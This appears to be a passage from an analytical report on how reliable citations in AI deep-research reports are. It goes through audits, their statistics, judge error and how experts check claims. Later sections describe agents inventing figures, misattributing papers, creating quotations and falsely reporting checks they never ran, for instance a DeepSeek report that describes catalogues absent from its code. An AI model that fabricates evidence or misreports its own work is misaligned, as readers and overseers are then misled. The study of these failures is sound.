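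The scripts may also have missed citations that the websites display in an unusual way. Perplexity's reports averaged 31 supported pairs in FACT, but only about six citations of any kind here. Gemini's figures are even harder to reconcile. Its answers listed 33.2 sources on average and left 14.5% of them uncited, which implies about 28 cited sources, but 23.9 statements with 0.2 citations each make only about five citations.

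The table itself may contain mistakes. For each of GPT-5 deep research, GPT-5's quick search and ARI, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, since a statement can be both relevant and unsupported. One of the two measures may have been calculated differently for those systems.

Perplexity's agent may still have been unreliable in August 2025, since its citation accuracy of 58.0% would mean that about two in five citations failed. But the 97.5% figure is not the share of its citations that were wrong, and it is too doubtful to use as the product's error rate.

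### Working links to pages that don't back the claim

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers published *Cited but Not Verified*, which tested how well the visible signs of a good citation predict whether the source supports the claim. They drew the questions from a pool of 130. A program used the formatting of the agent's reports to split them into sentences and find the citations, so no language model had to decide which link belonged to which sentence.

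A link at the end of a passage counts as the citation for all the preceding sentences that have no link. This follows common practice, but it can be unfair to the agent. If a paragraph opens with a general remark and closes with a cited figure, the source has to support both.

Each pair of a sentence and a source then goes through three checks:

1. **The link works.** The page has to open.
2. **The content is relevant.** A model judge decides whether the page deals with the same topic as the sentence. It receives only the first 5,000 characters of the page.
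3. **The facts are right.** A model judge compares the names, numbers, dates and assertions in the sentence with the page. The pair fails if the page contradicts them or omits them, or if the judge is uncertain.

The table gives the results on the last two checks, with models sorted by their score on the fact check. The second column is the share of questions on which the model produced a report with valid citations.

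| Model | Questions with a cited report | Relevant page | Passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
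| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30.0% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The gap between the last two columns is the most useful result. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% of the pairs passed the fact check. At least 46% of the pairs therefore failed despite linking to a relevant page, and a reader who clicked the link and skimmed the page would have seen nothing wrong.

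Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat its successor, Opus 4.6, by more than 20 points, and Haiku 4.5, a small model, came second. GPT-5.2 also outperformed GPT-5.4.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more are less accurate. They point to GPT-5 Mini, which had 1,272 cited statements and the lowest score of the closed models. This evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways. A test would need to vary the number of citations while keeping the model the same.

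It is also unclear how many questions the table's results are based on. Success rates such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions, but they match 25, 29 and 5 out of 30. The results may therefore be based on 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30, which would make small differences between models less meaningful than they appear when reported to one decimal place.

### Does more searching make the citations worse?

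When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a smaller share of the models' claims passed the fact check, although at least 92% of the links led to a relevant page at every limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: passed | Fewest claims that fit | Claude Opus 4.6: passed | Fewest claims that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
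| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

The paper's headline figure is an average drop of about 42%, meaning percentage points. It is the mean of the drops for two models, which differ too much for the average to describe either one. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points, or 79% of its starting score, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22.1 points, or 28%.

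The decline is also uneven. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall comes between 2 and 10 tool calls. Its score falls by less than 9 points from 10 to 100 calls, then by more than half at 150. Claude's score hardly changes after 50 calls.

Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of claims behind each percentage, but the percentages rule out some sample sizes. For example, a pass rate of 78.6% fits 11 claims out of 14, and no smaller sample produces it. The columns headed "fewest claims that fit" give the smallest sample that matches the results of all three checks at that limit, assuming that every claim went through all three. The real samples could be multiples of these numbers, such as 28 or 42 instead of 14.

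For GPT-5.4, the fall is clear even with the smallest possible samples. If 11 of 14 claims passed, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92%, still far above 16.7%. But this treats the claims as independent, and 14 claims may come from only a few reports. For Claude, the two end points alone are weak evidence of a real effect. Even with 40 claims at each end, chance would produce a gap of 22 points about 3% of the time, and with 5 and 19 claims it would do so often. The nearly steady decline over the seven limits is better evidence.

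Another difficulty is that the agent probably writes different claims at each limit. After two tool calls it has seen very few pages and may stick to simple statements from them. After 150 it can compare countries, combine studies and add figures, which gives it more to get wrong. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models that backed clinical claims with word-for-word quotes from sources. For Claude Opus 5, 59.3% of claims shorter than 25 words met the strict standard of support, compared with 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. The decline was smaller for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 77.5% to 69.8%. These results suggest that longer claims can fail more often even when the model does no extra searching, though the test did not involve deep research reports.

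The checking procedure may add to the effect because it compares a sentence with one source at a time. Suppose the agent reads Valmark's survey and a ministry budget, writes that opening hours fell while funding rose, and cites both. Neither source supports the whole sentence by itself, so both citations can fail the check even though the two sources together support it. An agent that has read more sources has more opportunities to write such sentences.

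The experiment is good evidence that links supported a smaller share of the claims in GPT-5.4's longer research runs. It is weaker evidence for the paper's explanation that the model handles facts less accurately when it has too much material. A further experiment could test that explanation more directly by giving the agent the same list of facts to report at every limit and letting the judge read all the cited pages together.

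### Rates published since May 2026

Later audits mostly cover open-source agents or specialised tasks, so they don't replace the 2025 figures for commercial products. They also show how much the measured rate depends on how an audit counts missing citations and partial support.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three open-source systems that held the top places in their category on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. They identified the sentences that need a citation, then counted those whose citations support them. A sentence that needs a citation but has no link fails, unlike in FACT. Over 20 tasks, 58.7% of these sentences passed for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The judge read the pages stored in the trajectory instead of fetching them again, so paywalls and dead links cannot explain the low scores.

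MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which are useless to a reader, instead of the original sources. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. Its reports still received quality scores close to MS-Agent's, so a high leaderboard rank is little evidence that a system's sources support its claims.

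On a larger set of 50 tasks, 64.5% of AI-Q's sentences passed. When Hirsch and colleagues scored only the citations, without penalising sentences that had none, the figure was 87.6%. A developer could truthfully advertise the higher figure even though more than a third of the sentences that needed support lacked it.

The failure rate also depends on how partial support is counted. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, a model judge examined 4,649 citations that led to real papers. It found full support in 37.4% of cases, partial support in 46.7% and none in 15.9%. The failure rate is therefore 15.9% if partial support is counted as support and 62.6% if it is not. A second judge put the share with no support at 10.6%. The rate also varied by model, from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, although GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations.

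Cited sources seem to contradict claims much less often than they simply fail to support them. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) covers 77,272 claims from four agents built on Codex, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Checkers verified 37% to 47% of each agent's claims, partially verified 27% to 42%, left 5% to 11% unverified, and refuted fewer than 2%. Wrong numbers accounted for most of the refuted claims from Codex, Claude and DeepSeek.

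Unsupported claims are still common in reports from small models. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tests an agent that runs on a four-billion-parameter model. Even in the agent's best configuration, about 42% of the cited claims had no support.

Newer and far larger models can also overstate what a real paper covers. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports a test in which six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received a set of papers and judged whether earlier work had already answered a research question. Their answers included 38 claims that a paper nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them, or 68%. The sample is small, with an uncertainty range of 38 to 100%, and the test covers only this kind of claim. A researcher who believes a false claim of this kind may drop a question that nobody has answered.

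## How far can the measured error rates be trusted?

The audits are good evidence that a substantial share of the citations in deep research reports fail. They are much weaker evidence of any one product's error rate, because the auditor's choices can change the measured rate by ten percentage points or more. They are weaker still as evidence for ranking products. Three audits from 2025 measured the citation accuracy of Perplexity's agent at 90%, 58% and 5%.

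### One agent, three scores

The 5% comes from FINDER, a benchmark introduced in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* by a team at the phone maker OPPO. FINDER keeps the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, but seven specialists expanded the prompts with instructions on length, scope and format. It uses the same formula for citation accuracy and the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

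| Agent | DeepResearch Bench | DeepTRACE | FINDER | Supported pairs per report, DeepResearch Bench | Supported pairs per report, FINDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | 66.0% | 40.8 | 76.6 |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% | 57.1% | 111.2 | 48.4 |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | 5.25% | 31.3 | 29.3 |

OpenAI's agent scored 12 points lower for citation accuracy on FINDER than on DeepResearch Bench, while producing nearly twice as many supported pairs. Dividing the supported pairs by the accuracy gives roughly 52 cited pairs per report on the old prompts and 116 on the new ones, so unsupported pairs rose from about 12 to about 40. The OPPO team attributes the lower scores to the harder prompts, which fits OpenAI's figures reasonably well. A prompt that requires a longer report produces more claims, and a smaller share of them are supported. Some of the new prompts also require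 things a web agent can't deliver, such as interviews with five to eight industry experts, so results on those tasks are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

The OpenAI system changed between studies, as did the prompts. Du and colleagues collected OpenAI's reports between 1 April and 8 May 2025, when the company added its cheaper o4-mini version. The OPPO team used the o3 research model through OpenAI's developer interface and published in December. DeepTRACE tested the product under the GPT-5 name. The OpenAI row may therefore cover three or more configurations. To isolate the effect of the prompts, someone would have to run the short and long prompts in the same week through the same interface.

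Perplexity's 5.25% is hard to believe. If a typical report had 29 supported pairs and they made up about 5% of the total, it would contain roughly 560 cited pairs, but Perplexity's reports on DeepResearch Bench had about 35.

A scoring rule may explain this. Under the method of Du and colleagues, a report scores zero if the judge extracts no cited statements from it, and that zero is included in the average. Suppose the software failed on 94 of Perplexity's 100 reports, and the other six were 90% accurate. The average would be 5.4%, very close to the published figure. This would also explain the 29 supported pairs, but only if the OPPO team departed from its own formula and averaged them over the reports that worked instead of over all 100. This explanation is a guess, but the team does describe trouble with the software and has no citation results for three other systems. The 5.25% figure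 is not a reliable measure of Perplexity's citation accuracy.

### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Every figure in the table depends on a model judge. These judges sometimes reject claims that the source supports and accept claims that it doesn't, and the errors only partly cancel out.

Suppose a report contains 1,000 cited claims and the sources support 850 of them. The judge accepts 90% of the supported claims, which is 765, and 20% of the 150 unsupported ones, which is 30. It accepts 795 in total, so the audit reports an accuracy of 79.5% when the truth is 85%. In general, if $p$ is the true share of supported claims, $s$ is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and $f$ is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, the measured rate $m$ is

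$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = 0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.795$$

The judge rejected 205 claims here, and 85 of those rejections, about two in five, were wrong.

The same judge would overstate the accuracy of a bad report. If only 40% of the claims were supported, the measured rate would be 48%. With these error rates, the judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below two thirds and understates it when the true figure is higher. The judge also shrinks the differences between products, so a true gap of 30 points is measured as 21.

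An auditor who knows $s$ and $f$ can work backwards to the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Du and colleagues come closest to providing both numbers. On their sample of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts, so $s$ is 0.96 and $f$ is 0.08. The correction only raises OpenAI's agent from 78.0% to about 79.5% and Perplexity's from 90.2% to about 93%.

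But a sample of 100 is too small to make those numbers precise. If, for example, 75 pairs were supported and 25 unsupported, which would fit the percentages, the judge wrongly accepted two of the 25. Its real rate of wrong acceptance could then plausibly be from 1% to 26%, and the corrected accuracy of OpenAI's agent from 74% to 81%. This is a decent estimate, but it is too imprecise to show whether OpenAI's agent cites better or worse than Google's, which scored three points higher.

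### How well the judges agree with people

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues hired two people to repeat 100 of DeepTRACE's support checks. The correlation between these two people's labels and the judge's was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate agreement. They say they read their results descriptively and do not treat the judge's output as the truth.

A correlation is hard to convert to an error rate because the result depends on what share of the pairs were supported. Suppose the people and the judge both gave yes-or-no verdicts and accepted the same share of pairs. A correlation of 0.62 would then mean that they agreed on 81% of pairs if they each accepted half, and on 93% if they each accepted one in ten. But in the second case, a judge that rejected every pair would have agreed with the people 90% of the time, so 93% is less impressive than it sounds. The DeepResearch Bench judge's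 correlation with people would be somewhere between 0.83 and 0.88.

That doesn't make it a better judge, because DeepTRACE's judge also had to assess sources that a statement didn't cite, often on debate questions, where it can be unclear what counts as support.

Another DeepTRACE result hints at which mistakes its judge made. You.com's research agent listed 57 sources per answer, of which perhaps 49 were readable, and 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support in any of them. If the judge had wrongly accepted just 1% of the pairings between a statement and an unrelated source, about 39% of the unsupported statements would have been matched to at least one of the 49 sources, and the measured unsupported share could hardly have exceeded 61%. This calculation treats the errors as independent, which they may not be. But it suggests that the judge rarely accepted unrelated pages, and that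 it disagreed with people when it accepted related pages that didn't quite support a statement or rejected pages that did.

Onweller and colleagues calibrated the fact-check judge in *Cited but Not Verified* by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. If they adjusted the judge's instructions until its verdicts looked right, they would need a fresh set of verdicts to test it. Even if they agreed with 45 out of 50 fresh verdicts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

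A judge might also favour reports from its own model family, a bias that Onweller and colleagues list among the limits of their method. Such favouritism can't explain the whole pattern in the table. OpenAI's agent beat Google's by 29 points with GPT-5 as the judge and lost by three with a Gemini judge on DeepResearch Bench, which fits the bias, but it won by nine on FINDER, where the judge was also Gemini. Giving the same pairs to judges from several companies would measure the effect. On the biomedical benchmark OpenBioRQ, switching to a second judge lowered the share of citations rated as having no support by about five points, even though the reports were the same.

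### When the judge can't see the passage

The relevance check in *Cited but Not Verified* uses only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about 800 words of English. Some of that text may be menus and advertisements, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found in text they extracted with a similar tool. The limit does little harm to judgments of relevance, because the opening of a page usually shows its topic.

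Limiting the judge to the first 800 words of a page would do a lot of harm to a fact check. If Ingrid Valmark's 38% stood in a table on page 12 of her survey, the judge would mark it as absent and the claim would fail. Onweller and colleagues state the limit for the relevance check but don't mention one for the fact check. Their pseudocode passes the same stored page text to both checks and doesn't show where the cut happens, so the limit may or may not apply to the fact check. This matters because leading models score lower in this audit than in any other.

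The experiment on search depth limits how many of the failures truncated pages could explain. With two tool calls, about 80% of the claims passed for both models, so truncation can't have lowered the pass rate by more than about 20 points at that depth. It could still have contributed to the decline at greater depths. An agent with two calls probably takes its facts from snippets and opening paragraphs, while an agent with 100 can reach tables and appendices, which a judge that sees only the start of each page would miss. Running the fact check again on full pages would be an easy way to find out.

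The judge can't read some of the cited pages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of sources that their tool failed to open, and say that a user probably couldn't open them either, which is true of dead links but not of journal articles that a university library pays for. If 15% of the citations went to such pages, the 79.1% accuracy for OpenAI's agent covers only the other 85%. Its accuracy over all citations would be 67% if none of the unread pages supported their claims and 82% if all of them did. This range is wider than the one from the judge's mistakes on DeepResearch Bench.

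In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, a blocked page seems to fail the later checks as well as the link check, since no model scores higher for relevance than for working links. The effect is small for the leading models, because at most 6% of their links failed.

Besides blocked pages and timeouts, the OPPO team describes a case in which the software mistook an ordinary journal reference for a web address, tried to fetch it and recorded an error. The team also gives three examples of addresses it calls non-existent or fabricated. Two of them are on the official domains of China's education ministry and Guangdong's provincial government. Both bodies have real websites, so these two links are at least as likely to have been blocked or mistyped as invented.

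Pages also change between the agent's visit and the auditor's. The library association may replace the 2024 survey with the 2025 edition at the same address, and the judge then finds 41% where the report says 38%. Onweller and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It mostly causes accurate citations to be counted as errors, because a later edit is far more likely to remove a supporting figure than to add one that happens to match. Auditors can avoid it by keeping the text the agent read, as Hirsch and colleagues did for their open-source systems, but outsiders rarely have that text for commercial products.

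### One link for four sentences

Auditors also have to decide which sentences a link covers. For example, a four-sentence paragraph about rural libraries might have one link at the end, to Valmark's survey. The survey supports only the last sentence, and the other three are general background.

Suppose a four-sentence paragraph has one link, and the linked source supports only the sentence just before it. Onweller and colleagues assign the link to all four sentences, so one citation out of four passes, or 25%. An auditor who assigns it only to the sentence it follows records one out of one, or 100%. Du and colleagues let the judge decide which sentences the link covers, so their method could give either result. Agents differ in where they place links, so the same rule can give one product a lower score than another with the same facts and sources.

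The measured error rate also depends on the size of the unit being checked. If a sentence contains five details and each has a 95% chance of being supported, all five are supported only 77% of the time.

A cited claim can fail a check and still be true. *Cited but Not Verified* calls its results factual accuracy, but its failures include claims that the cited page doesn't mention, many of which may be true. GPT-5 Mini's score of 38.9% therefore doesn't mean that 61% of its cited claims were false. In the investment memos described earlier, checkers refuted very few of the claims that they could not fully verify. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues state that they did not assess whether the answers were right.

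### How well do experts check these reports?

The judges' scores measure how well they agree with people, which assumes that the people are right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on specialists from fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author. They each proposed six research questions, chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about, and then judged 40 important or risky claims per report.

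A quarter of the items were test claims with known answers, which the researchers hid among the real claims. They made most of these by planting an error in a genuine sentence, such as a wrong source, a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The rest were narrow claims that their cited source clearly supported. The participants knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full payment depended on passing them.

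Experts checking reports on their own subjects judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of those claims were planted errors (unsupported claims), so someone who rejected everything would have scored 80%. Given that mix, the experts caught 51% of the errors if they judged every supported claim correctly, and 76% if they got every supported claim wrong. They therefore missed between about a quarter and a half of the errors.

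The figure doesn't apply directly to an ordinary report, where most claims may be sound. If the experts accepted 90% of the supported claims, they caught about 54% of the errors. At those rates, they would judge 83% of the claims correctly in a report where 80% were sound, but they would still miss nearly half of the errors, which matters more to a reader who wants to find them.

The task was also harder than an ordinary citation check. Huang and colleagues asked whether the wider scientific literature supports a claim, not only whether one page does, because a cited paper may be outdated or disputed. Verifying a single claim this way can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds. By comparison, Du and colleagues say a PhD-level evaluator needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a report's general quality thoroughly. An evaluator who spent all that time checking citations would have about a minute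 for each one in a report with 50.

The experts did much better when they had an argument to assess. In later rounds, an AI agent checked the same claims and, wherever it disagreed with the current label, submitted its own verdict with evidence. The expert then decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, the labels were right for 90.9% of the test claims. The improvement is plausible, since comparing two written arguments is easier than searching the literature from scratch, but it reflects the combined work of the experts and the agents. Some of it may come from experts accepting the verdicts of better agents.

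The team's own checking agent, which reads documents at length and asks follow-up questions about them, was 27.5 points more accurate on the benchmark than SAFE, an older checker built for simple factual claims. With a gap that large, a measured error rate could depend more on the checker than on the product being tested. But agents of this kind also proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels, so the labels may be biased towards the way these agents judge claims.

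These results also mean that some of the disagreement behind a correlation such as DeepTRACE's 0.62 may be human error. When a judge finds a supporting sentence that a tired annotator overlooked, the comparison counts it as the judge's mistake. Adding more annotators who each make a single pass would not necessarily fix this, because they can all overlook the same sentence. Rereading the source wherever the judge and the annotator disagree would separate the two kinds of mistake, and for a sample of 100 pairs that means a few dozen pages at most.

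## What do invented quotations and figures under real names look like?

Some research systems credit a real investor with a return that nobody has published, or attribute a real paper to someone who didn't write it. Journalists and authors who used AI tools have also published quotes that the people named never said. Readers easily miss these errors because the rest of the sentence is often true. Much of the evidence on invented content in research reports comes from *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, in which the OPPO team sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. Invented content was the most common, at 18.95% of the failures.

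### How the OPPO team sorted the failures

The reports answered FINDER's 100 expanded prompts. For example, one DeepResearch Bench prompt is a single-sentence question about how the need for closure (a dislike of uncertainty) affects whether people accept misinformation. The FINDER version requires a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. Each FINDER task also has three to five checklist items, 419 in all. One of this task's items requires a clear definition of the need for closure and a discussion of how psychologists measure it. An agent that only searches the web has no study of its own to put in a results section, so it must either summarise other people's results or make some up.

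The researchers built their list of failure types, called DEFT, using grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the material itself. For each record from nine agents, a model first analysed what had gone wrong, and then five language models from different companies labelled the failures. The number of labels varied widely between models. For one group of agents, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 proposed 17 each, while DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed 197.

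The team merged similar labels and dropped rare ones, which left 51. Over three rounds, researchers and models grouped these into the 14 types. In each round, three specialists independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records, then spent about five hours settling their differences. The team also tried the types on 36 records from two other agents and didn't need to add any new types.

| Stage | Failure type | What goes wrong | Share of failures |
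|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Failure to understand requirements | The report doesn't do what the user asked | 10.55% |
| Reasoning | Lack of analytical depth | The analysis is superficial | 11.09% |
| Reasoning | Limited analytical scope | The report covers only part of the problem | 0.90% |
| Reasoning | Rigid planning strategy | The agent keeps to a plan that no longer works | 5.60% |
| Retrieval | Insufficient external information acquisition | The agent relies on its parameters instead of searching | 16.30% |
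| Retrieval | Information handling deficiency | The agent finds useful material but doesn't use it | 2.26% |
| Retrieval | Information integration failure | Parts of the report contradict each other | 2.91% |
| Retrieval | Information representation misalignment | The report treats weak sources like strong ones | 2.91% |
| Retrieval | Verification mechanism failure | The agent doesn't check its sources | 8.72% |
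| Generation | Redundant content piling | The report repeats itself | 2.51% |
| Generation | Structural organisation dysfunction | The report is badly organised | 2.26% |
| Generation | Content specification deviation | The format or style is wrong | 10.73% |
| Generation | Deficient analytical rigour | The conclusions are vague or overconfident | 4.31% |
| Generation | Strategic content fabrication | The report contains invented data, methods or cases | 18.95% |

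The boundaries between these types are loose. When asked to model financial risk from ten years of data, WebThinker, an open-source agent, presented common knowledge about lending networks as a finding from that data. The team classified this as deficient analytical rigour, although it could just as well count as an invented result. The 18.95% figure may therefore leave out some invented content.

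### From a share of failures to a share of reports

The 18.95% figure is fabrications' share of all failures, not of reports or claims, so it doesn't measure how often an agent fabricates. An agent with five fabrications and five other failures in 100 reports would have a share of 50%, while an agent with 40 fabrications and 160 other failures in 100 reports would have a share of only 20%, despite having eight times as many fabrications.

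The OPPO team didn't publish the number of fabrications for each system. But they did publish a score $S$ for generation failures as a whole, which they calculated from the number of failures $E$ and the number of reports $|D|$:

$$S = |D|\cos\left(\frac{E}{|D|}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

With 100 reports, the failure count can be recovered from the score:

$$E = \frac{200}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{S}{100}\right)$$

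Gemini's agent scored 89.80, which works out to 29 generation failures in 100 reports. The same calculation gives 71 failures for OpenAI's o3 agent, 80 for Perplexity's and 87 for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All four results are whole numbers, which is a good sign that 100 is the right number of reports.

These counts include badly organised and wrongly formatted reports, so coders found fabrication in at most 29 of Gemini's 100 reports, and probably in fewer. The 12 systems averaged 78 generation failures per 100 reports. About half of these failures were fabrications, which suggests very roughly 38 fabrications per 100 reports. This estimate assumes that the published shares cover the same systems as the scores, which is unclear from the paper.

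Some of these apparent fabrications may be real facts. In one sample analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro was used to examine a report on Obsidian, a note-taking program. The report gave dates in July 2025 on which developers had archived two plugins, and Gemini labeled these "entirely false future events". The study came out in December 2025, so the dates were probably in the past when Gemini processed the report. Gemini seems to have treated the end of its training data as the present. It also classified a plugin called Obsidian Bases as nonexistent, but it would have had no record of a real plugin newer than its training data either.

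The team compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels with those of four specialists on the output of two agents. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for generation failures was high, about 0.9 for both agents, but it combines all five types of generation failure and covers only two open-source systems. The paper also doesn't describe anyone looking up disputed facts, so the specialists and Gemini could have agreed on the same mistake.

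### Is "strategic" the right word?

The OPPO team defines strategic content fabrication as plausible but unfounded material that creates a false impression of credibility. "Strategic" implies that the agent invents the material to create that impression, and the study has little evidence for this. The researchers told the models that coded the failures to label them rather than analyze their causes in depth. A false figure in a finished report doesn't show whether the agent had any sign that it was false.

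Suppose two agents write the same invented return for a fund. The first noted in its trajectory that it found no performance data, while the second made no such note and generated a percentage because sentences about funds usually contain one. Their reports would look identical, but only the first agent's trajectory would suggest that it was covering for data it had noted as missing.

The team's example from Perplexity's agent comes closer to that. The task was a statistical analysis of 20 years of literature on corrosion inhibitors for steel. According to the team, the agent recognised that it couldn't access the necessary databases but still filled the 11 chapters it had planned. This is better evidence than a false figure alone, although an agent that was only following its outline would do the same. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* correctly describes the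 18.95% as a share of errors, but its headline presents the result as a preference. "Invented evidence" would describe the same failure without implying a motive. To test motive better, researchers could give agents the same task with and without a demand for data, then compare the agents' notes with what they wrote.

### The investor with a 30.2% return

The example that The Decoder repeated comes from an essay by Kimi K2 on the investors Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. According to the essay, the "Duan Yongping Family Fund" had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023.

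At that rate, $1 would have grown to about $196. The OPPO researchers judged the figure "likely fabricated" because Duan is a private investor whose detailed results are generally not public. They didn't find a source that contradicted it, so they based their judgment on plausibility and the apparent absence of data. The word "audited" is a more definite claim to check, because an audited return should have an auditor and a document.

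Other details in the essay are hard to believe. It describes Duan buying $60 million of Apple shares within six weeks, based on a model with 350 million "high-net-worth" Chinese smartphone buyers. That number is absurd regardless of what Duan bought, because it is about a quarter of China's population. The essay also attributes to Munger a precise rule about how much borrowing to allow, which is much harder to disprove because he could have stated it in an unrecorded conversation.

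The prompt may have encouraged all this. The original question covered only the three men's investment philosophies, but the FINDER version required "authoritative empirical data support". The essay shows what a model can produce when a prompt requires private data. It may be poor evidence about deep research agents, because the OPPO team ran Kimi K2 through its developer interface without adding tools, so the model may not have searched the web.

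The essay also shows why a polished report is not reassuring. Kimi K2 had the second-highest quality score in the study, despite its 87 generation failures. The citation check produced no result for Kimi K2 and some other systems, so it couldn't have exposed the 30.2%.

### Real papers, wrong names and misplaced numbers

*ReportBench* describes a wrong name found during a manual check of a report from OpenAI's agent. The report was collected in July 2025, when the agent ran on o3, and dealt with text-to-SQL, the task of turning an ordinary question into a database query. It credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" and others with training a model by giving it a reward of 1 when its query produced the right answer and 0 otherwise. The report linked to a real preprint and gave the section number.

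That section does describe a reward scheme for text-to-SQL, but none of the preprint's authors is named Kulkarni. A researcher with that name had published on the same subject in a paper the report didn't cite. The error is harder to catch because a reader who searches for Kulkarni and text-to-SQL will find a real paper that appears to confirm the attribution.

*ReportBench* suggests that the model remembered Kulkarni's work from training and attached the name to the wrong paper. The agent could also have come across the name during its search and mixed up its notes. Its trajectory might have shown which happened, but the researchers had only the report.

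A reader can catch the error in seconds by comparing the name with the author list, but an automated check may still miss it. *ReportBench* has GPT-4o find the passage in the source most relevant to a statement and then compare the two. Here the passage is in section 3 and the authors' names are on the first page, so the passage could confirm the reward scheme without showing whether Kulkarni is an author. The researchers say their measure is sensitive to errors like this one, but don't report whether it caught this one.

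A wrong date can be easier to find. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report on the British competition regulator's investigation of Amazon. The report dates the closure of the case to February 2024, but the timetable on the official case page it cites lists the closure under 3 November. Reading the timetable is enough to catch the error. Checking only whether the page is on topic would miss it, because the regulator, company and case are all correct.

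In other cases the number is real but describes something else. Gemini's agent estimated the market on China's urban railways for carbon contact strips, which carry current from overhead lines to trains. The OPPO team traced the agent's assumption of six replacements a year to a 2017 report on high-speed trains. The agent had also found a 2023 paper about strip wear on the Guangzhou metro, but didn't use it for the replacement rate. Someone who searched the 2017 report would find the number, and to catch the error would also have to notice that the report covers high-speed trains.

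Other invented counts describe the agent's own work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) discusses a report by DeepSeek V4 Pro that compared two historical texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook. According to the report, the agent had catalogued 30 remarks about environment in Dugdale's text and 14 assertions about heredity in Estabrook's as an extra check on its results. The agent's code contained no such catalogue, only 10 features for one side and 11 for the other, which the agent had scored itself. The study found that the counts were invented by comparing the report with the code. A model judge that did not compare them gave the report full marks on every dimension.

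A reader can catch other false counts from the report alone. One report in the OPPO study claimed to cover more than 25 tablet models, but its specification tables listed 14.

### How a paraphrase gets quotation marks

Quoting someone means claiming both that they hold a view and that they expressed it in those exact words, so a quotation can be false even if the person agrees with all of it.

Suppose Valmark's survey report contains the sentence "Most branches that replied had cut evening hours first." The agent condenses this in its notes to "Valmark: evenings cut first", which gives the writing model a name and an opinion but not the original wording. Articles about surveys often quote the researcher, so the model writes "Evenings are always the first thing to go" and attributes the words to Valmark. If the notes don't separate copied words from summarised ones, nothing in them indicates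 that the model needs to go back to the source.

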